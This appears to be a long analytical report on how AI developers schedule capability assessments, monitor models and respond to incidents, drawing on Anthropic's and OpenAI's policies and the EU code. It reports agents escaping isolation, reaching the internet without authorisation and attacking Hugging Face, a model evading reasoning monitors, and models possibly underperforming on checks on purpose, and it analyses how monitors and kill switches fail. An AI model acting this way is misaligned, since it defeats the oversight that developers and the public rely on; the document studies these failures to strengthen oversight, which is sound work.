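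The method is safe because the quickest tier deliberately overestimates exposure, so a substance that passes would almost certainly pass a more careful study too. A light check of an AI model tends to underestimate what the model can do, because standard prompts and short runs don't bring out its full ability, so a pass is much weaker evidence. A developer that wants the advantages of tiers has to build in caution, for example by testing a version without refusal training and setting the pass mark well below the capability level that would worry it.

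### Anthropic's preliminary and comprehensive assessments

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had two levels. In the preliminary assessment, Anthropic asked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had a comprehensive assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

- On automated tests in risky fields, the model had gained the equivalent of at least a fourfold increase in effective compute.
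- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements in elicitation had accumulated.

A model met the first condition if its scores had risen as much as they would have from training the earlier model with four times the compute. The second condition was based on elapsed time because Anthropic had no good way to measure how much better prompting and tools had improved a model. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, although the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could still order a comprehensive assessment.

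That assessment had four parts. Staff had to map the most likely and most serious routes to harm, and run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the skills those routes required. They had to elicit the abilities of a version without safety training, using the resources a realistic attacker would have. They also made informal forecasts of how much the results would improve before the next round. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the model was far enough below each capability threshold. If staff could not show that it was, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

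For a model just below a threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. This was one of the better features of the scheme, because a model close to a threshold needs to be reassessed sooner than one far below it.

Version 3 dropped both numerical conditions. Extra analyses between the regular Risk Reports now depend on whether Anthropic judges a model "significantly" more capable or riskier than earlier ones, and Anthropic does not define "significantly" with a number. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the new policy as relying on flexibility and trust, because the company can change it at any time.

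There are reasonable arguments for the change. Anthropic had called the measurement of effective compute an open research question, and a judgement can account for things that a compute ratio leaves out, such as a new tool. But under version 2.2, an outsider who knew that a model's effective compute had grown fivefold could tell that a comprehensive assessment was required. Under version 3, the outsider would have to ask Anthropic whether a fivefold increase is significant.

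### OpenAI's scalable evaluations and deep dives

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has two levels of assessment. Scalable evaluations are automated tests with indicator scores that roughly stand in for capability thresholds. Deep dives are slower investigations that check whether those scores are right, and may include expert red-teaming, work by outside evaluators and laboratory studies. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deep dive if the evidence is unclear.

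The framework applies to new frontier models, updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability, and deployment changes that make an earlier report out of date, such as letting customers fine-tune the model. It has no fixed interval between assessments. OpenAI can run the automated tests on many versions without delaying its researchers, and reserve its experts for doubtful cases.

Whether this works depends on what OpenAI does after a light check raises a concern. It can add the High safeguards immediately and investigate later, as it did with ChatGPT agent. A quick, imperfect test is good enough for deciding to add safeguards, because a false alarm leads only to some unnecessary protection, but not for deciding to leave them off a model that might need them. The difficult cases are therefore updates that score just below an indicator, since the automated tests give no clear reason to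 look further and the experts may never see them.

### Light checks and full assessments under the EU code

The European Commission's code combines planned checks with a duty to respond to changes. The process runs as follows:

1. The developer sets trigger points in advance. It can define them by time, training compute, stage of development, number or type of users, inference compute (the computing power a model uses to answer) or affordances, meaning the tools and permissions the model has.
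2. At each trigger point, the developer runs a light check. This can be an automated evaluation, and it does not have to meet the code's detailed standards for model evaluations.
3. If the results are worrying, the developer looks at more risks, examines them in more depth or carries out a full assessment. Incidents and monitoring can lead to the same response.
4. In any case, the developer carries out a full assessment before placing the model on the market, and again if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold.

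Measure 7.6 gives examples of such grounds. The model may have had more training after its release, or gained tools or inference compute. People may be using it differently, or better evaluation methods may have cast doubt on the original results. A developer that deliberately changes the model must finish the full assessment before offering the new version on the market. Without this rule, customers could use the stronger version for weeks before anyone had properly assessed it. For other grounds, the code allows "a reasonable amount of time". The market deadline also doesn't apply to a change that only the company's own staff will use.

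The code also requires a developer to send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. This does not apply if the model's capabilities, behaviour and affordances have not changed since the last report, if the developer will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every risk the developer has identified. The second exception saves the developer from updating a report that it is about to replace, but the old report can go out of date if the new release is late.

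A reference model is normally an earlier model that has completed a full assessment with acceptable results. Under Appendix 2, a new model is similarly safe or safer than its reference model for a given risk if the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen, quick benchmarks show no more than a minor increase in ability, and no known difference between the two models would increase the risk. If the new model qualifies, the developer is exempt from six-monthly updates and does not have to give independent evaluators free access to the model for monitoring after release. The developer must justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office.

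This is sensible for a smaller or cheaper version of a model the developer has already assessed, but it is harder to defend for the newest model in a series that improves a little every month.

### What should prompt a new assessment?

The code leaves developers to choose their trigger points, and no single measure catches every change that matters.

| Measure | Good at catching | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
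| Training compute | Larger training runs, even before they finish | Better algorithms, new tools and longer reasoning |
| Time since the last assessment | Gradual changes that nobody measured | A large jump soon after an assessment |
| Benchmark scores | Improvements from any source | Abilities outside the benchmark, and gains once the model scores close to 100% |
| New tools or permissions | An unchanged model that can now do more | Tools that customers connect themselves |
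| Inference budget | Gains from longer reasoning or more attempts | Users who combine many separate sessions |
| Perplexity | Improvements in pretraining | Most of what a model learns after pretraining |

Compute is a convenient trigger for assessment because a developer knows in advance how much it will use, but software progress means the same amount can produce a more dangerous model each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, about nine months of software progress would be equivalent to quadrupling compute (ln 4 / ln 6 ≈ 0.77 years). A developer that kept its training runs the same size would never set off a trigger based only on raw compute, even as its models became more capable.

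Benchmark scores avoid this problem, but they are noisy. The best available score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the 90% confidence interval was almost 5 points wide, or about four months' progress at that rate. If a developer set its trigger at a 3-point gain, an update with no real improvement could trip it, and one with a real gain of 5 points might not.

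Changes to tools and inference budgets are easier to handle because somebody at the company has to approve them. For example, a developer that wants to raise a model's limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens per task can require a light check at the new limit before anyone changes the setting. The check takes little effort and addresses a real danger, since AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress in its simulated attack when it reached 100 million tokens.

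It is probably best to track several measures and run a light check whenever any of them changes enough. This will cause more false alarms than relying on one measure, but each false alarm would lead only to a few hours of automated testing.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues for using perplexity to compare models and limit their development. The paper's figures are logarithms of perplexity, the same quantity as the loss in a scaling law, so lower is better. OpenAI measured them on internal code that the models had not seen.

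If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a log-perplexity of *L* means that the model assigns the correct next token a geometric average probability of *e*^−*L* over all the tokens. The table converts Pachocki's figures to these probabilities.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
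| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A more recent model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Not yet known |

A change of a few percentage points has thus accompanied very large changes in what models can do. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level. He expects more such changes between 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks AI could produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as early as 2027. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor models reaches a specific milestone.

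According to Infocom, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, would base the limits on perplexity and other evaluations. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not suggest a number for the first limit or a date for adopting it.

Besides missing gains from step-by-step reasoning, perplexity has three other weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges:

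- Developers use different training data and test data, so their figures are hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- Nobody knows the lowest loss that any model could reach. Near that floor, a small improvement in perplexity may mean a large gain in ability.

A fixed trigger would be hard to choose because the same improvement could be a routine update or an enormous jump, depending on the unknown floor. In the scaling law *L* = *E* + *A* / *C*^α, *E* is the floor and *C* is compute. Suppose α is 0.1 and a model's *L* falls from 0.76 to 0.71. If the floor is 0.30, the improvement is equivalent to about three times as much compute, since (0.46 / 0.41)^10 ≈ 3.2. If the floor is 0.60, it is equivalent to about 42 times as much, since (0.16 / 0.11)^10 ≈ 42.

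Omitting later training is a bigger problem. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. In those years, models learned to reason at length and use tools. A developer that relied on a perplexity trigger might have gone the whole period without a new assessment.

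Outsiders would also struggle to check the figures. Infocom reports that they cannot verify scores measured on OpenAI's private code, and PYMNTS reports that Microsoft's AI chief does not think different companies' scores are directly comparable. How a model divides text into tokens also affects its score. thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in its method of doing this after GPT-4.

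Perplexity still has one clear advantage over compute because it reflects better algorithms as well as larger clusters. For this reason, a METR employee whom thezvi quotes, speaking in a personal capacity, thinks it is a much better basis for pacing development than compute alone. It can also be measured during pretraining, before the model can do the tasks in most dangerous-capability tests. These are good reasons to use it as an early trigger for examining a new base model more closely, but they don't justify skipping an assessment when perplexity stays the same.

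### How long does a result stay valid?

A developer also has to decide how much time may pass between full assessments. Suppose some measure of ability, such as the length of task a model can complete, doubles every *T* months. After *t* months it will have grown by a factor of

*G* = 2^(*t* / *T*)

If the doubling time is four months and assessments are six months apart, *G* = 2^1.5, or about 2.8. By the end of the interval, the newest model could complete tasks almost three times as long as the assessed model could. *G* is sensitive to the doubling time, rising to 4 at three months and falling to 2 at six months.

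The same formula shows how long an assessment can last. Suppose a developer has a safety margin of *M*, meaning that the measure could grow by a factor of *M* before it reached the unacceptable level. The longest safe interval is

*t* = *T* × log₂ *M*

| Safety margin | Ability doubles every 2 months | Every 4 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.2 months | 2.3 months | 4.7 months |
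| 2 times | 2 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| 4 times | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |

A six-month schedule with a four-month doubling time therefore needs a margin of at least 2.8. The margin usually has to cover assessment errors and safeguard failures as well as growth. A developer that has a margin of 4 but reserves a factor of 2 for weak elicitation should plan to reassess after four months, not eight.

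Anthropic's first policy used a sixfold buffer, also measured in effective compute. With a test at every fourfold increase, this left a factor of 1.5 for everything else. Anthropic later dropped the buffer because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to justify a precise figure. This is a fair criticism of the number six, but a developer without even a rough margin cannot tell whether its testing interval is too long.

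If an assessment takes a month, the developer has to start it a month before the interval ends. With a four-month doubling time, ability grows by a factor of about 1.19 during that month. If a model's margin is smaller than this, its ability would exceed what the last assessment covered before the next one was finished, even if staff started the next one immediately. The developer would then have to stop improving the model, restrict it or add the stronger safeguards without waiting for the result.

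A fixed schedule also assumes that progress will continue at the same rate. Anthropic explains doubling the rate of progress with the example of a developer whose effective compute grows ninefold in a year, threefold from more hardware and threefold from better algorithms. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold. A trigger at every fourfold increase would then go off about every four months instead of every seven or eight, while a six-month deadline would not change. This is a good reason to combine a deadline with a measure of capability.

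Even then, the formula's maximum interval assumes steady growth, and some abilities may appear abruptly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes in capabilities and behaviour as a limitation of its argument about misalignment. Developers need light checks between full assessments partly to catch changes that the average trend did not predict.

### How many dangerous checkpoints would a light check miss?

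Suppose a developer produces 100 checkpoints, and 5 of them are dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The developer's light check flags 95% of the dangerous checkpoints (its sensitivity) and passes 80% of the others (its specificity).

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to full assessment | 4.75 | 19 | 23.75 |
| Passed by the light check | 0.25 | 76 | 76.25 |
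| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

On average, the developer does about 24 full assessments instead of 100 and misses 0.25 dangerous checkpoints. Only a fifth of the checkpoints it examines in depth turn out to be dangerous, which staff may find frustrating. The check is still useful because a checkpoint that passes has about a 0.3% chance of being dangerous, compared with 5% for a randomly chosen checkpoint before the check.

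With an average of 0.25 missed checkpoints per batch, the developer should expect to miss two or three dangerous checkpoints over ten batches. If the check catches or misses each one independently, the chance of missing at least one in a single batch is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. The misses may also cluster, because five checkpoints from one training run probably have similar weaknesses and behavior. A test that fails to bring out an ability in one of them could easily fail with all five.

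The developer can miss fewer dangerous checkpoints by lowering the score at which the check flags a model. If this raises sensitivity to 99% but lowers specificity to 60%, the developer does about 43 full assessments and misses 0.05 dangerous checkpoints on average. That is 19.2 more assessments and 0.2 fewer misses, or 96 extra assessments for each miss avoided. If a full assessment costs $500,000, the stricter check is worthwhile when a missed checkpoint would cause more than $48 million of expected harm. That threshold is low for a model that could help with a major cyberattack.

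The 95% sensitivity is the weak point in this calculation. A developer can measure specificity fairly well because it has plenty of harmless checkpoints, but to measure sensitivity it needs models it already knows to be dangerous, and it may have very few. It could run the light check on versions that a full assessment has found dangerous, or on models that staff have fine-tuned to have a dangerous ability. If the check caught 19 out of 20, the measured sensitivity would be 95%, but the 95% Wilson interval would run from about 76% to 99%. At the lower end, the developer would miss more than one of the five dangerous checkpoints on average.

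Known examples can also be easier to catch than new ones. A model that staff trained to hack will probably do so when asked, while a new model might recognise the check and perform badly on purpose. Developers therefore need to send some checkpoints to full assessment regardless of their scores. Choosing these at random would rarely find a miss, since only about one in 300 of the checkpoints that passed is dangerous. Choosing those with the largest changes in training, the widest access or the strangest results makes more sense.

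### When small improvements add up

A light check can work correctly every time and still miss a large change that builds up in small steps. Suppose a developer requires a full assessment whenever a model's score on a hacking test rises by at least 10%. The last fully assessed model solved 40% of the exercises, and each of the next five updates improves its score by a twentieth.

| Version | Exercises solved | Gain over the previous version | Gain over the assessed model |
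|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed model | 40.0% | | |
| Update 1 | 42.0% | 5% | 5% |
| Update 2 | 44.1% | 5% | 10.3% |
| Update 3 | 46.3% | 5% | 16% |
| Update 4 | 48.6% | 5% | 22% |
| Update 5 | 51.1% | 5% | 28% |

Suppose a developer must do a full assessment when a model improves by 10%, and it makes five updates that each improve the model by 5%. If the developer compares each update with the one before, no update requires a full assessment, although the final model is 28% better than the one it assessed (1.05^5 ≈ 1.28). If it compares each update with the assessed model, the second update requires a full assessment.

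Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic compared a new model with the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment, which is the safer comparison. The present policy is less clear. Under version 3.0, Anthropic compared a new public model with those in its most recent Risk Report. Under version 3.4, it compares the new model with every model whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed, including in a system card. If each small update has a system card that briefly analyses its risks, the baseline could rise with every release. The next Risk Report would still have to cover the latest public models, so this drift could continue for months but not indefinitely.

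The EU code's reference model prevents drift as long as the developer keeps using the same one, because minor gains over a fixed model soon add up to more than a minor gain. But the code does not require the developer to keep it. A model that qualifies as similarly safe still goes through the full assessment process before release, though with some lighter duties, and it may then qualify as a reference model itself. The developer could compare model B with A, then C with B, and so on, as long as each step remained small. The code's safety margins and the duty to justify each comparison make this harder, and an alert official at the AI Office might notice the pattern. The simplest remedy would be to require every report in such a series to compare the new model with both the original reference model and the latest one.

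Measurement error makes small improvements harder to detect. If two models attempt the same 200 independent exercises, both score near 40%, and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If the new model scores the same as the reference model, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval for the difference is 1.645 × 3.5, or about 5.7 points, so the developer can't rule out a 5-point improvement.

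A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore a poor reason to call two models similar, because a small test will often fail to detect a considerable difference. The developer should decide how large an improvement it could tolerate and show that the upper limit is below that figure. Reducing the limit from 5.7 to 2 points would require about 1,600 exercises instead of 200. That is feasible for short automated tasks, but very expensive for a simulated attack that takes each model many hours.

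The reference model's assessment can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. If a new elicitation method shows that the reference model was much better at hacking than its developer had thought, the assessments of all later models that relied on comparison with it are unreliable too. When evaluation methods improve, the developer should first repeat the tests on the reference model. If the old result no longer holds, a light check showing that a new model is as safe as the reference model offers very little reassurance.

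## What does monitoring add after a stage has been passed?

When a developer approves a stage, it relies on predictions about how the model will behave and how well the safeguards will work. The most obvious purpose of monitoring is to stop harm that has already begun, but it also tests those predictions against evidence collected while the model is training or in use.

Suppose a developer lets a coding agent work unattended on the grounds that the agent's environment has no route to the internet. A monitor then detects that the agent has downloaded a file from a public website. Stopping the agent ends the immediate danger, but the download proves that a route exists, so the developer can no longer rely on its approval of any other agent in the same environment, including those that have done nothing wrong.

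### From an alert to a restart

A complete response to an alert has five steps:

1. A monitor, an employee or an outsider notices something unexpected.
2. Staff investigate what happened, what harm could follow and which assumption the event contradicts.
3. They restrict the model or halt the work wherever that assumption matters.
4. They assess the risk again, using the new evidence and any new safeguards.
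5. They restart the work under conditions that the new assessment supports, or leave it stopped.

The response can fail at any step. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. A month earlier, another team had seen an agent use the board and agents reach the internet without permission. The on-call staff nevertheless decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Two weeks later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

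The staff may have been right that the agents were doing no damage on 27 June. But the evaluation depended on the agents being isolated, and the alert was good evidence that they weren't. If OpenAI had required staff to halt an evaluation whenever evidence contradicted an assumption it depended on, they would have had to stop this one even if they saw no immediate danger.

In July the response failed at the first step. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the evaluation, and the company learned of the breach a week after it happened.

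The European Commission's code turns the later steps into commitments. Under Measure 4.2, a developer that finds a model's risk unacceptable, or can reasonably foresee that it soon will be, must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then identify, analyse and judge the risks again before it proceeds.

A restart can be gradual, as when OpenAI reviewed its halted research jobs one by one after the July attack. This is sensible because different jobs depend on different assumptions. For example, a job that never runs code need not stay halted because of a weakness in the environment where models run code.

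### What developers watch

In training, the main concern is a model that acts outside its task. OpenAI monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations. According to Help Net Security, its automated investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to bypass safeguards. These are fairly easy to define in training because the model has no legitimate reason to do any of them.

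Internal use is harder to monitor because employees deliberately give the model access to code, messages and the internet. An agent that copies a file to an outside server may be stealing data or doing what an engineer asked, so the monitor has to know what the task was. OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools, but only "most" internal and external deployment settings overall. A lack of alerts from the remaining settings is not evidence of how the model behaves there.

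After release, a developer also has to look for harm that its own records don't show. Measure 3.5 of the European Commission's code requires developers to gather information about a model's capabilities, propensities, tools and effects. The code's examples include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find flaws, and searches of public forums and known malware. Outside sources are especially important for a model with published weights, because people can run it on their own computers, where the developer has no logs.

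Under the same measure, the developer must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought if available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not train on their tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. These protections matter because evaluators may find problems that a company would prefer to handle privately.

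The code also links monitoring to forecasting. Developers must make their best efforts to gather information that improves their estimates of when they will reach the next risk tier. If customers are already using a model for work that the developer did not expect to be possible for another year, the developer probably needs to start assessing the next model earlier.

### The September incident

Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, a Spanish-language news report, says that on 20 September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI obtained limited internet access without authorisation and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not. Staff were confused about whether to stop it, and it continued until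 someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later.

OpenAI noticed the problem much faster than in July, when it took a week, but it was still slow to respond. Its August rule gave staff 30 minutes to either show that a serious alert was false or pause the activity. This alert was true, so if the rule covered the run, staff should have stopped it about two hours earlier.

The halt that followed went far beyond the run in question. IT之家 reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. According to The Insider, a Russian news outlet, training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. Such a long halt makes more sense as a response to a failed assumption than to a conversation with a chatbot alone, because the incident cast doubt on the isolation that other models' training depended on.

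OpenAI has since tried to remove the need for a decision in cases like this one. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on the company's November scheme, says that training work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This rule works for training because no model in training is supposed to have live access, but it would not work for internal deployment, where employees connect models to the internet every day.

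Cutting models off from the internet also does not change what they would do if they had access. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, a post by the blogger thezvi, discusses OpenAI's earlier trouble with its long-running model. It praises the company for taking the model offline, but does not accept catching escape attempts as even a medium-term solution, because models will get better at escaping. It argues that developers can learn from incidents if they use them to find the underlying problem, but that fixing only the latest symptom leaves them with a "time bomb". A new assessment after an incident should therefore examine both the gap the model used and its propensity to do the same thing elsewhere.

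### Control Room

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. When a researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation, Control Room assigns it an identification number. The job sends this number to the inference engine, which runs the model, each time it requests output. The engine checks with Control Room before producing anything and refuses the request if a monitor or a person has ordered the job to stop.

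The refusal applies to every model and every engine the job uses. It can take up to 35 seconds after the order to take effect, because the system briefly stores permissions to handle the large number of requests. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because researchers write the code for their own jobs and change it often. A stop that depended on this code could fail if the code was faulty. There are far fewer ways to obtain output from a model, so they are easier to control. Diario TI reports that OpenAI also searches continually for engines started without Control Room, whether by accident or on purpose.

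If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests until it is working again, which engineers call failing closed. This prevents an attacker or a model from keeping a job running by disabling the service that could stop it. However, one technical fault can halt all the research that depends on the system, including safety research. When OpenAI announced the system, it had already applied this rule to all research on frontier models and expected to extend it to other research within days.

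Control Room could also help when an assessment turns out to be wrong. OpenAI requires every research job that involves agents to have an approved safety case. If an incident undermines a safety case, staff could in principle use the job numbers to stop every job that relies on it, not just the one that set off the alert.

The 35 seconds are counted from the order to stop, but in September staff took two and a half hours to decide whether to give that order. With the same delay, Control Room would have made almost no difference. It would have helped a great deal if the monitor had issued a stop order and the run's own code had failed to carry it out. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's announcement does not explicitly connect the system with the September incident.

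The system has other limits. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that a stopped job may continue to run without further output from the model. A harmful program that the model had already started might therefore keep going. The system covers only research, and OpenAI has not published how quickly it can withdraw a model from customers. It also has not released independent test results, the number of jobs it has stopped or the share of those stops that were false alarms. That share would be useful to know because frequent false alarms put pressure on staff to make the monitors less sensitive.

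### What does it prove if the monitors stay silent?

Months without an alarm are evidence that a model behaves well, but how strong the evidence is depends on how much the monitors cover and how much they catch. Let *N* be the number of sessions, *c* the share that the monitors cover, *d* the chance that they detect serious misbehaviour in a session they cover, and *r* the true rate of such misbehaviour. Each session then sets off a true alarm with probability *r* × *c* × *d*. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on *r* when there are no alarms is

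*r* ≈ 3 / (*N* × *c* × *d*)

With 90% coverage and 80% detection, 100,000 sessions are equivalent to 72,000 perfectly monitored sessions, so the bound is 3 / 72,000, or about 4 in 100,000.

| Chance of detection | Equivalent number of perfectly monitored sessions | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72,000 | About 4 in 100,000 |
| 50% | 45,000 | About 7 in 100,000 |
| 20% | 18,000 | About 17 in 100,000 |
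| 5% | 4,500 | About 67 in 100,000 |

Monitoring can give a much lower bound than a test before release. If 3,000 trials without a failure give a bound of 100 in 100,000, the monitoring in the top row gives one 24 times lower, and it is based on real work. But that bound still allows a rate of 4 in 100,000, which would mean about 400 cases of serious misbehaviour over the next 10 million sessions.

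The calculation assumes that misbehaviour in one session does not change its likelihood in another, and that misbehaviour is no more common in the sessions that the monitors miss. The second assumption is more doubtful, because a model that can tell when it is unmonitored, or a criminal who has learned what sets off an alarm, may cause misbehaviour only in the sessions that the monitors miss. In the extreme case, the model could misbehave in all 10,000 unmonitored sessions, or 10% of all sessions, without setting off an alarm.

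The detection rate is itself an estimate. A developer can measure it by planting recordings of known misbehaviour among ordinary ones and counting how many the monitor flags. If it flags 16 out of 20, the measured rate is 80%, with a 95% Wilson interval from about 58% to 92%. If the true rate is 58%, the bound rises from 4 to about 6 in 100,000.

Detection also depends on staff, who dismissed the significance of the true alarm on 27 June. If they wrongly dismiss half of all true alarms, an 80% detection rate is effectively 40%, and the bound doubles to about 8 in 100,000. A developer that reports "no confirmed incidents" should therefore also report how many alarms it investigated, how it dismissed them and how often a second reviewer disagreed.

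### When a model becomes harder to monitor

Monitorability can fall even if nobody changes the monitor. A model might write down less of its reasoning, use shorthand that the monitor misreads, or learn which actions get flagged. An assessment based on the old detection rate then underestimates the risk.

In the example, suppose that further training reduces the detection rate from 80% to 20%. If all 100,000 sessions without an alarm took place at the lower rate, the upper bound on the misbehaviour rate rises from 4 to 17 in 100,000. The monitors would also miss 82% of future misbehaviour instead of 28%, allowing for the sessions they do not cover. Multiplying the bound by the share missed gives the upper bound on unnoticed misbehaviour. It rises from about 1.2 to about 14 in 100,000, or nearly twelvefold, although the model may not be behaving any worse.

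A developer that doesn't measure monitorability separately can therefore misread the number of alarms. If alarms fall by three-quarters after an update, the model may have improved or the monitor may have become less effective. The developer needs to run its planted examples again, preferably with misbehaviour from the updated model, before it concludes that the model has improved.

In some tests, OpenAI's November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better than the September model, GPT-6 Astra, at evading monitors of its reasoning. A detection rate measured on the September model would therefore probably overstate how well the same monitor works on the November one. The two models' similar alignment scores do not make up for this, because alignment tests also depend partly on detecting bad behaviour.

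The European Commission's code treats this kind of change as something regulators should know about. Its examples of information for the AI Office include whether a model's chain of thought is less legible to people. It also notes that a safeguard can damage monitoring, for instance if training on examples of undesirable behaviour makes that behaviour harder to identify later.

A developer that stores complete transcripts can later run a better monitor over old sessions and find some of what the earlier one missed. The earlier approval becomes more credible if the better monitor finds nothing, but if it finds ten serious cases, the developer has to reopen the decision, even if the incidents happened months ago.

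### Reporting serious incidents

An incident at one company can contradict another company's assumptions. The European Commission's code therefore lists serious incidents and near misses involving "a similar model" among the reasons to update a model's report. For this to work, companies have to find out about one another's incidents, and regulators have to hear about them promptly.

Under Commitment 9, developers must track, document and report serious incidents. The deadline for the initial report depends on the harm:

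| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A developer must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The report goes to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities. It covers the dates, the victims, the chain of events, the model's part in it and the developer's response. The developer can establish the root cause after the initial report, but must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must also report any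 related patterns from its monitoring, including near misses, and keep the records for at least five years.

The deadlines begin when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. OpenAI established on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its agents were probably responsible. Under the five-day rule, a developer in that position would have until 25 July to report. A company with worse monitoring would have even longer, which is an unfortunate incentive to monitor less. The code partly counters this by requiring developers to check police reports, the press, social media and incident databases, and to make it easy for other people to report incidents.

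Voluntary disclosure has been less reliable. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. On 5 September, a day after the researchers published their report, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this publicly. It promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour in the coming weeks.

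OpenAI has since published a series of reports on such behaviour, including one on the September incident. The code would not necessarily have made the wiki episode public either, because its incident reports go to authorities and thousands of unwanted posts on an abandoned website might not count as serious harm. But the posts were valuable evidence that agents could write to websites outside the company.

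### What if the alarm comes too late?

Monitoring detects things that have already happened, so it offers little protection against harm that is quick and irreversible. Fortune raises the possibility of an attack on a bank or a hospital. If an agent shuts down the equipment in an intensive care unit, an alert 15 minutes later may be too late to save the patients. Once someone has copied weapon instructions or stolen a model's weights, an alert cannot undo it.

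OpenAI concedes that safeguards need to "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". An agent that issues one command a second could issue 35 more in the 35 seconds after the order to stop, and 900 during the 15 minutes that OpenAI's monitor had to raise the alarm in September. For catastrophic actions, safeguards must come first, for example by keeping the agent off the hospital's network or requiring a person to approve each command. These measures slow the work down, which is a good reason to reserve them for the worst cases.

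But many serious harms take time. In OpenAI's replay of the July incident, the new monitors raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point when the agents had originally breached Hugging Face. A criminal campaign can last much longer. Suppose someone plans to use a model to attack 40 hospitals at a steady rate over ten days, and the developer closes the account at the end of the second day. About eight hospitals will have been hit, but the other 32 may be spared if the attacker cannot continue with another account or another company's model.

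Monitoring can also reduce the damage after a failure. If an agent posts a password on a public website, a prompt alert lets the company change it before many people have tried it. If a model has put a security flaw into the company's code, staff can use records of the model's work to find all the code it worked on. Even when an accident can't be undone, an alert can prevent the same thing from happening to the next customer.

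When a developer approves a stage, it should therefore credit monitoring only with preventing harm that would otherwise occur after a realistic response time. That time runs from the misbehaviour until it stops. In September it was almost three hours, even though the alert came within 15 minutes. A developer can measure response time by running unannounced drills, including some at night and at weekends, and using the slow responses as well as the average. If the drills usually take an hour but sometimes take six, a safety case that relies on stopping an attack within 35 seconds is badly wrong.

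## Who checks the assessments, and have they changed decisions?

A developer designs most of its own tests, estimates how fast its own staff would react to an alarm, and then decides whether the result is good enough to go ahead. It loses money if it decides not to. It therefore matters a lot whether anyone without that financial interest can see the evidence, object to the judgement and get a decision changed.

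### Who can object inside the company

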